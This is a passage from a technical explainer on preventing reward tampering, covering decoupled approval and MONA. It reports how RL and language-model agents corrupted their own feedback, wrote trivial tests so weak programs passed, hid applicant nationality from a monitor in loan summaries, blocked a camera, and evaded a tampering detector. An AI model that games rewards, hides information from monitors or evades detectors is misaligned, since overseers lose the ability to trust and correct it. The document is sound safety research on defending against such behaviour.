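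The general rule is that coupled approval trains the agent to choose the action with the highest value of

δ(s, a) + expected corruption in the next state.

Uesato and colleagues use this to work out how large a corruption must be to reverse the overseer's ranking. Let a* be the action the overseer prefers and a′ a worse one. Suppose that one possible next state adds L to the feedback, that no other state adds anything, and that a′ is more likely than a* to lead to that state, by a difference in probability of D. The agent will prefer a′ if

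L > (δ(s, a*) − δ(s, a′)) / D.

Work scores 4 more than Press. If the button always works, D is 1, and Press becomes the better choice when the bonus is above 4. The bonus here is 10, so the assistant does better to press. If the button worked half the time, the bonus would have to exceed 8, so Press would still be better. If it worked 30% of the time, the bonus would have to exceed 13.3, so Work would be better. A large enough corruption can make an action the agent's best choice no matter how bad the action is.

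A myopic agent gains nothing by going out of its way to find a button that raises its score, but it will press one that it passes while doing approved work. In Uesato and colleagues' simulated world, an agent trained on coupled approval gathered apples as intended until it came across the blocks that stored its feedback. It threw a block to raise its score, then went back to the apples. It tampered much less often than an agent trained with ordinary RL. If approved work never brings an agent near such opportunities, myopia alone may be enough to prevent tampering.

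The protection also depends on what counts as one action. People can judge an instruction such as "reorganise my files" more easily than every click involved, so Uesato and colleagues expect real systems to use large actions. But one large action can include both setting up a corruption and benefiting from it. If a designer combined the two steps of the example into one action and used their total feedback as its score, Prepare would again score highest, with 27.

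### Approval before the action

An overseer can stop an action from corrupting its own score by scoring it before the agent acts. In a scheme that Uesato and colleagues call human-in-the-loop approval, the agent sends a person a written description of its proposed action and acts only after the person has scored it. The designer can also have the agent do nothing if the score is too low. When the overseer scores Press, nobody has pressed the button yet, so the agent receives a 1.

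| First action | Total feedback in ordinary RL | Approval after the action | Approval before the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Press | 16 | 11 | 1 |
| Prepare | 27 | 2 | 2 |

The last two columns assume myopic training, which is still necessary. Prepare corrupts the feedback on the second action, and can do so even if the overseer scores that action in advance. An agent that added up its scores would still get 2 + 25 = 27 by choosing Prepare.

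Byrnes argues that if a person rates an agent after it acts, the agent may be able to get a high rating by brainwashing that person. If the person judges the plan beforehand, a plan to brainwash them usually gets a low score, because they haven't been brainwashed yet.

Scoring every action in advance is impractical at scale. Uesato and colleagues' agents trained for roughly 100 million steps, and a person who spent ten seconds on each would need more than 30 years without a break. The agent would also have to wait for a score before each action. In one task Knox and Stone used, the agent acted about every 150 milliseconds, faster than a person can react.

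In *Human in counterfactual loop*, Christiano suggests consulting a person on a random share of decisions, say 0.001%, and having the system predict the person's answer for the rest. That would reduce 100 million reviews to about 1,000. However, he allows the person to answer long after the decision, by which time the action could have affected the answer. To prevent this, the person would have to review each sampled action before the agent carries it out, or review one it never carries out.

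Even a score given in advance can be wrong, because the proposal itself can mislead the overseer. Suppose the assistant describes Press as "recalibrate the feedback display" and the overseer gives it 8 because it sounds useful. Press now scores higher than Work, although nobody has interfered with the scoring system. Christiano recognises that training would favour proposals that distort a person's judgement merely by being seen, and says that some researchers consider this a fatal flaw. He hopes that overseers could also approve or disapprove of the steps in an agent's reasoning, and so reject a search for misleading descriptions before it produced one. They would then have to understand the reasoning, which may be harder than understanding the proposal.

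## Decoupled approval: scoring an action other than the one taken

Scoring an action in advance stops it from corrupting its own score, but the agent then has to wait for the overseer before every action. Uesato and colleagues designed decoupled approval to avoid this wait. At each step, the agent carries out one action and receives a score for another, drawn separately from the same policy. If the agent presses a button that inflates scores, the inflated score applies to the second action, which could be any action the agent might have taken, so pressing the button gets no special credit.

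The action that the overseer scores is called the query action, and decoupling means that the agent learns from feedback on something other than what it has just done. Everitt and others proposed an earlier form in 2017, in which the agent receives feedback about randomly chosen states. In decoupled approval, the overseer scores actions only for the state the agent is in, so the overseer's effort goes into situations the agent meets. When Kumar, Uesato and colleagues shared drafts on the forum LessWrong, they described decoupled approval as closely related to Christiano's approval direction and to counterfactual oracles, which are question-answering systems that never train on an answer a person has read.

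### The policy-gradient algorithm

The agent's policy π has adjustable parameters θ and assigns a probability to each action in each state. Decoupled approval policy gradients, or DA-PG, repeats four steps:

1. Observe the current state s.
2. Draw an action a and a query k from π(· | s), independently of each other.
3. Carry out a, which leads to a new state s′, and receive the observed score for k, which is d̃ = c(s′, k, δ(s, k)).
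4. Update the parameters: θ ← θ + α d̃ ∇ log π(k | s).

As before, δ is the overseer's true approval and c is the corruption function. In the update, α is a small step size, and ∇ log π(k | s) is the direction to move the parameters to make k more likely. A higher score moves the parameters further in that direction. The action a doesn't appear in the update, and can affect it only by changing the state s′ in which the score arrives. If the agent always used its action as its query (k = a), this would be ordinary coupled approval training.

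Suppose the assistant in the three-action example draws Press as its action and Work as its query. Pressing the button turns the overseer's 5 for Work into a 15, so the update raises the probability of Work by three times as much as it should. On another step the assistant draws Press both times, sees an 11 and makes pressing more likely. Individual updates can therefore be badly wrong, but the errors balance out because the assistant is just as likely to ask about Press when it presses the button as when it doesn't.

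### Why the corruption cancels

The proof assumes that corruption is additive and independent of the query, so the observed score is δ(s, k) + cₛ′. Leaving out the step size, the average update is

E[(δ(s, k) + cₛ′) ∇ log π(k | s)]

= E[δ(s, k) ∇ log π(k | s)] + E[cₛ′] × E[∇ log π(k | s)].

The first term is the update the agent would receive if nobody had interfered with the feedback. The second term splits into a product because cₛ′ depends on the action, and the agent drew the query independently of the action. Its last factor is zero:

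E[∇ log π(k | s)] = Σₖ π(k | s) × ∇π(k | s) / π(k | s) = ∇ Σₖ π(k | s) = ∇1 = 0.

Action probabilities sum to 1, so no update can raise them all. A bonus that is the same for every query therefore has no average effect on the policy. In coupled training, the action taken is also the query, so the expectation doesn't factor and the bonus is credited to the action that caused it.

If the assistant presses the button with probability p, the average score for every query rises by 10p:

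| Query | True score | Coupled score | Decoupled average | Decoupled average if p = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 5 | 5 | 5 + 10p | 8.3 |
| Press | 1 | 11 | 1 + 10p | 4.3 |
| Prepare | 2 | 2 | 2 + 10p | 5.3 |

Work scores 4 more than Press for every value of p. When the assistant chooses each action a third of the time, its average feedback is 6 with or without decoupling. Coupled training credits the whole bonus to Press, while decoupled training spreads it evenly over the three queries.

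Decoupled approval is also myopic, so Prepare gets no credit for the 20 points it adds to the second score. Those points go to whichever action the assistant asks about at the second step.

The bonus cancels out only on average. It still makes the scores noisier because it appears in some and not others, so the agent may need many more scores to learn that Work is better.

The proof doesn't require the overseer to recognise tampering. Press gets a 1 because pressing a button isn't useful work. In the Alignment Newsletter, Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher who later worked on *MONA*, gives the example of an assistant that proposes to rewrite the file where it stores its user's ratings. The overseer only has to notice that rewriting the file doesn't help anyone, not that it would corrupt the assistant's training. This makes the method more robust than one that relies on the overseer to spot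 and punish every kind of tampering, though the overseer must still avoid rewarding tampering.

### Update incentives and convergence incentives

Researchers use causal influence diagrams to work out what an agent that maximises a known utility would want to influence. Uesato and colleagues instead start from the learning algorithm, which they treat as a random process that produces a sequence of policies, and define two ways in which its incentives can be aligned.

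An algorithm has aligned update incentives if its average update never lowers expected approval in any state. Let R(θ) be the average true approval of an action drawn from the policy with parameters θ. The condition is

R(θ after the average update) ≥ R(θ before it).

An algorithm has aligned convergence incentives if its policies converge, with probability 1, to an approval-optimal policy. Convergence incentives concern the policy the agent ends up with, unlike update incentives, which concern the direction training pushes the agent at each step.

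Since the average DA-PG update equals the update without corruption, many guarantees for ordinary policy gradients carry over. Uesato and colleagues prove aligned update incentives for a policy with one parameter, which sets how often the agent follows each of two fixed experts. On average, training moves the parameter towards the expert whose actions the overseer prefers.

The guarantee of convergence to the best policy applies only when expected approval, as a function of the parameters, has no suboptimal peaks where training could get stuck. Neural networks generally don't meet this condition, so the guarantee doesn't cover them. Ordinary policy gradients have the same limitation even when the feedback is perfectly secure.

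### The Q-learning version

Q-learning is another common type of RL. The agent keeps an estimate Q(s, k) of the score for each action in each state, and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. In decoupled approval Q-learning, or DA-QL, the agent again draws its action and query separately. It then moves its estimate for the query part of the way towards the observed score:

Q(s, k) ← (1 − α) Q(s, k) + α d̃.

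Decoupling alone is not enough here. Uesato and colleagues show this with a two-action problem. The overseer gives the good action a 1 and the corrupting action a 0, but the corrupting action adds 10 to whatever feedback arrives next.

Suppose the agent prefers the corrupting action. Most of its scores then include the bonus, including those for its occasional queries about the good action, which return 11. The estimate for the good action rises slowly until it passes the estimate for the corrupting action, which is near 10. The agent then switches to the good action and the bonus disappears. Its frequent queries about the good action now return 1, so that estimate falls quickly. The estimate for the corrupting action is still near 10 because the agent has rarely queried it since switching, so the agent soon goes back to corrupting its feedback.

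The action taken and the action scored are drawn independently at each step, but both draws depend on the agent's current policy, which changes during training. Over training as a whole, the agent asks about the corrupting action mostly during periods when it also takes that action. This is confounding, because the policy is a common cause that makes the two occur together.

An importance-sampling correction removes the confounding by making the step size larger for queries that the agent was unlikely to make:

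α = α₀ / (M(s) × probability of querying k in state s).

Here α₀ is a constant and M(s) counts the agent's visits to the state. A query with a 5% chance uses a step 19 times as large as a query with a 95% chance. The rare query happens a nineteenth as often, so the two estimates update equally on average. When the bonus disappears, both estimates now fall. DA-PG needs no separate correction because its update uses ∇ log π, which equals ∇π divided by π and so already includes the division by the query's probability.

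With the correction, and a finite table of states and actions, Uesato and colleagues prove that the difference between any two estimates converges to the true difference in approval:

Q(s, k) − Q(s, k′) → δ(s, k) − δ(s, k′).

The estimates may stay inflated, but they end up in the right order, with Work ahead of Press by 4. DA-QL therefore has aligned convergence incentives.

They ran each algorithm 100 times on the two-action problem from random starting estimates, and counted a run as favouring the good action if the estimates did so on more than 80% of steps:

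| Algorithm | Runs favouring the good action |
|---|---|
| Coupled Q-learning | 0% |
| DA-QL without the correction | 15% |
| DA-QL | 98% |
| Coupled policy gradient | 0% |
| DA-PG | 95% |

DA-PG failed when its starting point was so unfavourable that the agent didn't explore enough to learn the good action. The two versions of DA-QL usually learned opposite behaviour, even though they received feedback from the same overseer. Looking only at what the feedback rewards would not reveal this difference, so Uesato and colleagues analyse the algorithm itself.

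They also generated 1,000 random problems with ten states and four actions each, and made the corruption larger than the rewards. DA-PG achieved more than 80% of the overseer's own return in every problem, while the coupled version did so in 35% of them.

### Self-aggrandising actions

Suppose the button replaced every score with an 11 instead of adding a fixed amount. The average score for a query would then be (1 − p) times its true score plus 11p, and Work would lead Press by 4(1 − p). Training would still push the assistant towards Work unless it always pressed the button, though it would learn more slowly the more often it pressed. The method can therefore cope with some corruption that isn't additive.

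The assumption that corruption affects all queries alike is much harder to drop. Uesato and colleagues call an action self-aggrandising if taking it raises the feedback specifically for queries about that action. For example, an assistant might send its user an article on why assistants should send more articles. If the article persuades the user, sending articles gets a higher score from then on, while the scores for other actions stay the same.

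In the three-action example, suppose pressing the button adds 10 only when the query is also about Press. The average scores are then 5 for Work, 1 + 10p for Press and 2 for Prepare. Press overtakes Work once

1 + 10p > 5, or p > 0.4.

Once the assistant has stopped choosing Prepare, the average update makes Press rarer if its probability is below 0.4 and more common if it is above. As Press becomes rarer, its score falls further. An assistant that starts by choosing each action a third of the time is below this threshold, and the average updates of a simple policy-gradient agent lead from there to Work.

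Decoupling still helps in this case. In coupled training, Press would score 11 no matter how rarely the assistant chose it, but here it gets the bonus only if the assistant both presses the button and asks about pressing it. Uesato and colleagues suggest that aligned update incentives might still hold with high probability if self-aggrandising actions are unlikely enough at each step, but they leave a rigorous treatment to future work.

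In general, Press overtakes Work when p exceeds 4 divided by the bonus, so a bonus of 100 lowers the threshold from 0.4 to 0.04. This threshold assumes that the effect wears off at once. If the article changes the user's mind permanently, p is the chance that the user is already persuaded, and sending the article once could raise that chance to 1. Every later query about sending articles would then receive the full bonus.

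### The Unlock Door experiment

Uesato and colleagues tested the method with neural networks in REALab, the simulator from Kumar and colleagues that stores feedback in two movable blocks. The agent collects apples in a 3D world, which it sees from a first-person view. Moving the offset block corrupts only the next score, while moving the base block corrupts all later scores.

In the main task, Unlock Door, small apples worth 1 each lie in a large room. A large apple worth 10 is behind a door, which opens when the agent stands on a sensor. Collecting the large apple ends the episode, so the best strategy is to gather the small ones first.

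The overseer was a program. Uesato and colleagues first trained a reference agent that read the true rewards directly, without going through the blocks. They then used its estimate of each action's long-run value as the basis for approval:

approval of k = Q(s, k) − average of Q(s, ·) over all actions.

This overseer knew a good deal about collecting apples but did not try to recognise or penalise tampering. An episode counted as tampering if the true and observed feedback ever differed by more than 10. By that measure, the reference agent tampered in 6% of episodes. It had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so this rate roughly indicates how often an agent knocks into them by accident.

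| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Mean true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard RL | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval policy gradient (coupled) | 18% | 13.4 |
| DA-PG | 6% | 13.7 |
| Approval Q-learning (coupled) | 26% | 9.5 |
| DA-QL without the correction | 19% | 10.2 |
| DA-QL | 12% | 11.9 |
| Reference agent | 6% | 14.8 |

Decoupling reduced tampering by both the Q-learning and policy-gradient agents, and brought the policy-gradient agent down to the accidental rate. But most of the total reduction came from switching from standard RL to coupled approval. With Q-learning, that switch cut tampering from 78% to 26%, and decoupling cut it by another 14 percentage points. With policy gradients, the switch cut tampering by 60 points and decoupling by another 12.

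The first drop in tampering should not be credited entirely to myopia, because the feedback also changed. The standard RL agent had to discover how to earn apples, while the approval agents learned from an overseer that already knew. This difference could account for some of the drop in tampering, and probably for much of the gain in return. The policy-gradient comparison also involves a change of algorithm, since the standard RL agent used Q-learning. The comparison between coupled and decoupled agents is cleaner, because they differ only in which action the overseer scores.

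The results are averages over two training runs per agent, each tested on 5,000 episodes. Tampering rates differed by less than 3% between runs, except for standard RL, which varied by 20% across three runs. The gap between 18% and 6% is therefore unlikely to be due to chance alone, though two runs are few. Chance is also a doubtful explanation for why DA-QL tampered more than the reference agent, though the Alignment Newsletter suggests it. Uesato and colleagues think the correction may work less well when a neural network estimates the scores.

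They suspect that REALab itself breaks the assumption that corruption affects all queries alike. If so, the experiment is some evidence that decoupling works even where the proof doesn't apply. REALab also shows that a constant shift is harmless to an agent trained on approval. Random movements often displaced the blocks for a whole episode, but this only added noise for the approval agents. Agents trained to copy a demonstrator received each demonstrated action as a number through the same blocks, so a shift gave them the wrong action to copy. Their returns were about a quarter to a half of what they achieved with secure feedback.

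A second task, Seek-Avoid, showed no benefit from decoupling. Standard RL agents tampered in 68% of episodes, but every approval agent, coupled or decoupled, did so in only 1% to 3%. For this task, the researchers had trained the overseer to avoid tampering, using a penalty based on direct access to the true rewards. They did so because an overseer that ignored tampering often disturbed the blocks itself, and agents trained on its scores did the same. Decoupling removes the gain from corrupting feedback, but an agent can still learn to tamper from an overseer that ignores tampering.

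### Penalising detected tampering

A more obvious approach is to detect tampering and punish it. Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network on labelled examples to estimate the probability of tampering. They subtracted a penalty from the reward based on that probability and ended the episode if it exceeded one half. When tested on a standard RL agent that was not used to train it, the detector caught every episode with tampering. Adding the detector to the reference agent reduced tampering from 6% to 2%.

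An agent that learned from corruptible feedback with this penalty still tampered in 84% of episodes, slightly more than without the penalty, and its return was only 1.2. In 46% of episodes, it tampered and the detector did not end the episode. The penalty left the incentive in place because undetected tampering was still rewarded as much as before, and the agent learned to do it.

Uesato and colleagues conclude that detectors work best alongside a method such as decoupled approval. The agent is penalized for tampering that the detector catches, and decoupled approval leaves it no reason to look for tampering that the detector misses. They also suggest using a detector to decide whether to deploy an agent. But an agent that learned to evade that detector during training will pass the test while still tampering.

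### Irreversible tampering and the cost of queries

REALab resets at each episode, putting the blocks back in place. In the Alignment Newsletter, Rohin Shah objects that real tampering often can't be undone this way. Decoupled approval ensures that an agent that tampers while exploring won't learn to do it again. This is enough if serious damage takes many acts that each do a little harm, but it doesn't help if the first act rewrites the agent's reward function, because the damage happens before learning can prevent it.

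Shah added in 2020 that an agent able to reason about its actions in advance might never tamper if it had no incentive to, whereas deep RL systems at the time learned mainly from experience. Today's language-model agents do reason before acting, but the proofs don't address whether that reasoning leads them to the behaviour that training rewards.

A designer could lower the risk by using a more cautious policy to choose actions than to choose queries. The cancellation proof requires the query to come from the policy being trained, but the action only has to be independent of the query. An assistant could therefore ask about pressing an unfamiliar button while a more cautious policy chose its action. However, it would then learn mostly about the states that the cautious policy reaches.

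Decoupling also makes the overseer's job harder, because the overseer has to imagine the result of a query that the agent never carried out, rather than look at what happened after an action. A user can easily judge whether an assistant should have sent an email it didn't send, but would find it harder to judge a change to a large program that nobody has run.

Each update also needs a score, and REALab's agents used far more scores than people could provide. Uesato and colleagues point to later versions of TAMER and COACH that learned Atari Bowling and simple Minecraft levels from less than 15 minutes of human feedback. Those results suggest that learning from approval can require much less feedback, though the experiments didn't test decoupling.

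### Later work and language models

There appears to be no published test of decoupled approval on a language model, though the idea has had some influence on how researchers think about training such models. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared training a model on its final answers with training it on each step of its reasoning. They call decoupling "a particularly pure version of process-based feedback", because the feedback can't depend directly on outcomes. Their experiments didn't test decoupling, since people judged steps the model had written, and the tasks were school mathematics problems in which the model had no way to tamper.

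When Farquhar and colleagues developed MONA, they kept the combination of approval and myopic optimisation but left out the independent query. They describe decoupled approval as similar in aim, with "stronger assumptions and more conceptual implementations". Heath's follow-up, *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), replaces the ideal overseer in one of MONA's test environments with learned models and also does not use decoupling.

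The closest experiment on language models is in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025). Two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, did a task and then graded their own work. In one condition, the grade was the reward. In another, the models still graded themselves, but an external measure of quality set the reward. Africa and Ting call this separation of grade from reward "decoupling", which differs from the sense used in decoupled approval.

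When Llama's grades for its own news summaries set its reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the measured quality of the summaries stayed around 0.05. With an external reward and no self-grading, quality was about 0.20. Grades exceeded quality by about 0.92 when they set the reward and by about 0.55 when they didn't. Separating the grades from the reward therefore reduced the inflation, but the models were still overconfident.

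This is a test of securing the reward process, since the models could no longer affect their reward by grading themselves. Decoupled approval is for cases where the agent can still corrupt its feedback. It wouldn't have helped the self-grading models, because the inflated grade was part of the response, so a second response drawn independently as a query would also have included an inflated grade.

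Decoupled approval would be easy to try on a chat assistant. The assistant would generate two replies to each prompt and send one, and the overseer would score the other. A reply that somehow altered the rating system would then gain nothing, provided the change affected all scores equally. Flattery would be harder to deal with, because the overseer has to read a reply to score it, so a flattering reply can raise its own score even if the assistant never sends it.

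## MONA: short-horizon optimisation with far-sighted approval

MONA (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval) goes back to scoring the action the agent actually took. As with any coupled method, the agent can still gain by corrupting the score for its current action. Farquhar and colleagues, who published the method at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2025, accept this because they worry more about multi-step hacks. Each early step gives an agent another chance to weaken the evaluation of later ones, and a long series of actions can lead to situations no overseer has seen.

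Developers usually deal with reward hacking by changing the reward after they notice the bad behaviour. MONA doesn't require them to notice it. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to make money by sending phishing emails. A scanner catches the malicious code, and the developer trains the agent to avoid setting off the scanner. Ordinary RL might then teach the agent to compress the code first so that the scanner misses it. Under MONA, compressing the code earns credit only if the overseer thinks it is useful, whether or not the overseer has ever thought about evasion.

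The example works only if compressing the code and sending it are separate steps. If the agent did both in one action, avoiding the scanner's penalty would raise the score for that action, and MONA would reinforce it.

### The two objectives

In state sₜ, an ordinary RL agent chooses the action a that maximises

r(sₜ, a) + E[γr(sₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁) + γ²r(sₜ₊₂, aₜ₊₂) + …].

A MONA agent chooses the action that maximises

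rᴵ(sₜ, a) + rᴬ(sₜ, a).

Here rᴵ is the instantaneous reward, which the environment gives for this action alone. The approval rᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. In the trip-booking example, only the approval would reward asking for a passport number.

Approval replaces the expectation in the first formula. It has to be a prediction, because if the overseer waited to see the results, the agent's objective would again depend on later rewards.

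After the agent finishes an episode, the training program splits it into single-step episodes, adds the approval for each step to that step's reward, and runs an ordinary policy-gradient update.

Scoring every step is not enough to make a method myopic. David Lindner, a DeepMind researcher who worked on MONA, said on the AXRP podcast (Filan, 2025) that "process supervision" once meant something very like MONA to some researchers, but now usually means rewarding individual steps while still optimising the sum of the rewards. An agent trained that way would still choose Prepare. Lindner considers reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of training chatbots on people's ratings, already close to MONA because developers typically optimise one response at a time.

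### Which incentives remain

Farquhar and colleagues compare the two objectives using causal influence diagrams. They prove that when a MONA agent chooses an action, it has a control incentive over the resulting state and over the instantaneous reward and approval for that action. It has no control incentive over later states or rewards. An ordinary RL agent has a control incentive over all of them.

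The proof follows the arrows from the action to the utilities. In ordinary RL every later reward is a utility, and the action can reach each one through a chain of states:

action → resulting state → later states → later rewards

For a MONA agent, the only utilities are the scores for the present action:

action → resulting state → instantaneous reward and approval

The action still affects later states and rewards, but no arrow leads from them to anything that counts towards this action.

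This result assumes that approval doesn't depend on later events. The agent still has a reason to manipulate the approval it is about to receive, for instance by making a human rater believe that an action will turn out well.

In the three-action example, the agent never benefits from Prepare, as with any myopic training on approval. It doesn't benefit from Press either if the training program has the whole score before the action takes effect. But MONA's score consists of approval and an instantaneous reward, and the instantaneous reward often reflects a result that nobody can measure in advance. Suppose the overseer sends the approval beforehand and a sensor reports the instantaneous reward afterwards. If the button adds 10 to the sensor's reading, Press gets 11 in total and the agent learns to press it. A designer who collects approval in advance must therefore still protect the instantaneous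 reward.

### What good approval can achieve

A myopic agent is only as far-sighted as its approval. Farquhar and colleagues prove two results about how well MONA can perform when the approval comes from an expert's value function, which gives the return the expert can expect from each state. Let π be the expert's policy and s′ the state that follows the action. The approval is then

rᴬ(s, a) = E[V_π(s′)].

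This is how well the expert would be expected to do if it took over after the action.

If the expert's policy is optimal, MONA also produces an optimal policy. The agent then maximises the instantaneous reward plus the best return available from the next state, and a policy that does this in every state is optimal by the Bellman optimality condition.

If the expert is not optimal, MONA still does at least as well as the expert from every state:

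V_MONA(s) ≥ V_π(s).

This holds because the instantaneous reward plus the approval equals Q_π(s, a), the return from taking action a once and then following the expert. The MONA agent picks the action that maximises this sum, so its choice is at least as good as the expert's own. By the policy improvement theorem, making such choices in every state cannot lower the return.

Suppose the expert in the three-action example tosses a coin to choose between Work, with a true total of 10, and Press, with a true total of 6. An agent that copied the expert perfectly would average 8, whereas a MONA agent with approval based on the true scores always picks Work and gets 10.

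The second theorem does not quantify how much better than the expert MONA will be. Filan proposed testing this in Go by training a program on approval from a strong amateur and seeing how far it surpassed that player. Lindner thought this was a great experiment.

Both theorems measure performance by the environment's reward, which may be the corrupted one. If the approval accurately predicts the observed feedback in the three-action example, Prepare gets an approval of 25 on top of its reward of 2, and a MONA agent chooses it just as an ordinary RL agent would. The theorems therefore show that MONA agents can be competent, but not that they will be safe. For safety, the approval has to predict the intended reward or come from an expert who would not exploit the hack.

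### Writing tests and then code

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three environments where they expected ordinary RL to learn a multi-step hack. In the first two, the agent was Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash, and each episode had two steps. The ordinary RL and MONA agents received the same kinds of score at each step and differed only in whether the second score also counted towards the first action.

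The first environment represents work that a developer cannot fully check, so part of the evaluation depends on the agent. The agent reads a simple Python problem and writes ten tests for it. A second language model, which doesn't change during training, scores the tests for validity and correctness, but its instructions don't mention how much of the problem the tests should cover. The agent then writes a program. The program's score is the share of the agent's own tests that it passes, minus a small penalty for length. An agent can cheat by writing tests that are correct but trivial, and then a program that can do little except pass them.

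The agent trained on 649 problems and was evaluated on 500, each with ten to twenty tests that it never saw. Gemini was already good at such problems, so Farquhar and colleagues left room for improvement by telling it that it was a bad programmer and should write an incorrect solution. They believe that this unusual starting point affected exploration and learning in subtle ways.

They trained ten agents with each method, using different random seeds. After 300 to 400 training steps, both kinds of agent were writing better programs, but the ordinary RL agent's tests were already narrower. After about 500 steps, it typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. When the problem was to sort a list, it tested only an already sorted list and wrote a program that returned the list unchanged. Later in training, it switched to writing programs that always returned the same value.

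The ordinary RL agents achieved higher observed returns, but the MONA agents did better on the held-out tests. Farquhar and colleagues confirmed that both kinds of agent had tried the hack during training, so the MONA agents didn't avoid it merely by failing to find it.

It is less obvious why the MONA agents wrote good tests. Trivial tests are correct, so an overseer who looked only at correctness would score them as highly as thorough ones. Likewise, if Work and Prepare both scored 5 in the three-action example, myopic training would not reinforce one over the other.

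Filan pressed Lindner on this point. Lindner's main explanation was that the model scoring the tests probably gave thorough ones higher scores, although it was instructed to assess only correctness. Lindner also expected that, even without this tendency, the agent would not start out writing trivial tests and training would not push it towards them. Filan doubted this because trivial tests are the shortest and simplest to write. The researchers did not run a version that rewarded only correctness, so the disagreement can't be settled from this experiment.

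Lindner defends the set-up as realistic because a person who couldn't judge the tests properly would still find it odd to see the same one ten times. This is plausible for crude hacks like these. But it means MONA needs an overseer who at least slightly prefers good first steps to the first steps of a hack, even without recognising the hack.

The agents could also hack the reward entirely within the second step, by writing a program that recognised each test input and returned the expected answer. Agents trained with either method sometimes did this, though Lindner recalled seeing it more often with ordinary RL. MONA does not prevent this hack, because it takes only one action. The researchers discouraged it with the length penalty, since such programs tend to be long.

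### Loan decisions

In the second environment, the agent can secretly pass information from its first step to its second. It reads an invented loan application and writes a summary that should leave out the applicant's nationality. It then accepts or rejects the application based only on the summary. A monitor, which is another language model, deducts up to 1 point if the summary mentions or hints at nationality. The decision earns 1 point if it matches the answer in the data and loses 1 point if it doesn't.

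Farquhar and colleagues designed the data to reward the use of nationality. An applicant's cash flow, meaning whether income exceeds expenses, matches the right answer 70% of the time, and nationality matches it 100% of the time. An agent that ignores nationality can therefore average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points per decision, while one that uses it can average 1.

Five agents were trained with each method. The MONA agents scored close to 0.4, while the ordinary RL agents scored higher than is possible without using nationality. Yet the monitor's penalties were below 0.002 for both groups, so it detected almost nothing wrong with their summaries.

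To check that nationality was causing the decisions, the researchers changed the nationality in each application and left everything else the same, including the right answer. The ordinary RL agents then did much worse, while the MONA agents were unaffected. The ordinary RL agents had learned to write summaries that conveyed nationality without the monitor noticing, and they used this information in their later decisions.

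In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty for revealing nationality, so that mentioning it earned points. The ordinary RL agent still concealed it, so the penalty may not be why the agents hid the information. The researchers think Gemini already tended not to mention nationality before this training, so the agent rarely tried mentioning it openly. The experiment is good evidence that rewarding the final decision can teach an agent to hide information in an earlier step, but much weaker evidence about the effect of the monitor.

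Farquhar and colleagues also checked whether the hack needed both steps. They had an untrained copy of Gemini make the decisions from the agent's summaries. Early in training, the copy did nearly as well as the ordinary RL agent, so the hack was mostly in the summary. Later the agent did considerably better than the copy, which suggests that the agent had learned to coordinate how it wrote and read the summaries.

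Ordinary RL thus began with something close to a single-step hack that worked on any reader. MONA prevented this too, because it did not reward the summary for the decision that followed.

Nothing rewarded the MONA agents for including useful facts in their summaries either. Lindner thinks they did so because the task was easy, with short applications and no limit on the length of the summaries. Lindner would expect worse decisions if the applications were long and the summaries had to be short. The overseer could address this by scoring whether the summary contains the relevant facts, which still wouldn't reward the agent for hiding nationality in it.

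Filan also suggested that a summary might reveal nationality by accident. MONA would then reward the agent for using this information in the second step, since the decision earns its own reward. Lindner agreed that this might happen with stronger training, particularly for a fact as simple as which of two nationalities an applicant has. He thought a hack that needed more information was much less likely to arise by accident.

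### Blocking a camera

Training language models over many steps was difficult at the time, so Farquhar and colleagues studied longer hacks in a simple grid world called Camera Dropbox, based on a 2015 proposal by Stuart Armstrong. The agent moves around a 4 × 4 grid and can push two boxes towards a hole in one corner. It earns 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 points per step. A camera watches the hole and ends the episode when it sees a box fall in, so the agent is supposed to deliver only one box. The hack is to block the camera's view with one box, which lets the agent deliver both before the episode ends.

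Most moves earn no immediate reward, so a myopic agent needs approval to learn the task. The researchers calculated an ideal policy that delivers exactly one box, and used its value function as the approval. Blocking the camera doesn't raise this approval, because the ideal policy would not deliver a second box.

This protection depends on the kind of hack. Blocking the camera benefits the agent only if it then takes actions that the ideal policy wouldn't take. But after Prepare, the agent gets the extra 20 points whatever it does next, so even an honest expert's value function would favour Prepare if it predicted the observed feedback.

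The agent trained with MONA delivered one box as intended, whereas the agent that optimised over the whole episode blocked the camera. The researchers got these results by calculating the best policy directly from a table of states. They found the same contrast when they trained neural networks with PPO, a policy-gradient algorithm, and averaged ten trials for each method. Heath found in the researchers' released data that ordinary RL ended with a hacking rate of 91.5% and MONA with 0%.

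MONA could reduce hacking both by removing the later reward for a hack and by changing what the agent explores, since approval guides it towards useful first steps. To isolate the first effect, Farquhar and colleagues started PPO from a policy that always blocked the camera, so a failure to discover the hack could not explain why the agent avoided it. Under MONA, the agent stopped blocking the camera and learned the intended behaviour in about as many steps as an agent starting from scratch. All three trials had similar results.

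### The auction experiment

Results were inconclusive in another environment, where two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. Each agent valued each item at a set amount, and its reward for winning was that amount minus the price. In each episode, each agent valued the item more highly than the other did in exactly half of the auctions. In some versions, the agents could also send each other messages.

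The researchers expected MONA agents, which learned from one auction at a time, to bid up to their limits. They expected ordinary RL agents to learn that they could take turns, letting whichever agent valued the item more win it for almost nothing.

The MONA agents bid competitively, as predicted, but the ordinary RL agents ended up doing so too. The ordinary agents often tried to collude during training, and earned more when they did, but never settled on collusion. Farquhar and colleagues suspect that the learning set-up was the cause, because two agents were learning at once and the episodes were much longer than in the other language-model tasks.

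This outcome doesn't count against MONA, since there was no lasting hack for it to prevent. It shows that ordinary RL may not learn a multi-step strategy even when there is an incentive for it and the agents have tried it. Ordinary RL did learn the hack in the three successful environments, so they are good tests of whether MONA can prevent one, but they give little idea of how often ordinary RL would produce one in practice.

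### Optimising over several steps

MONA and ordinary RL are the two ends of a range. In between, an agent can optimise the rewards for its next M actions and rely on approval for everything after that:

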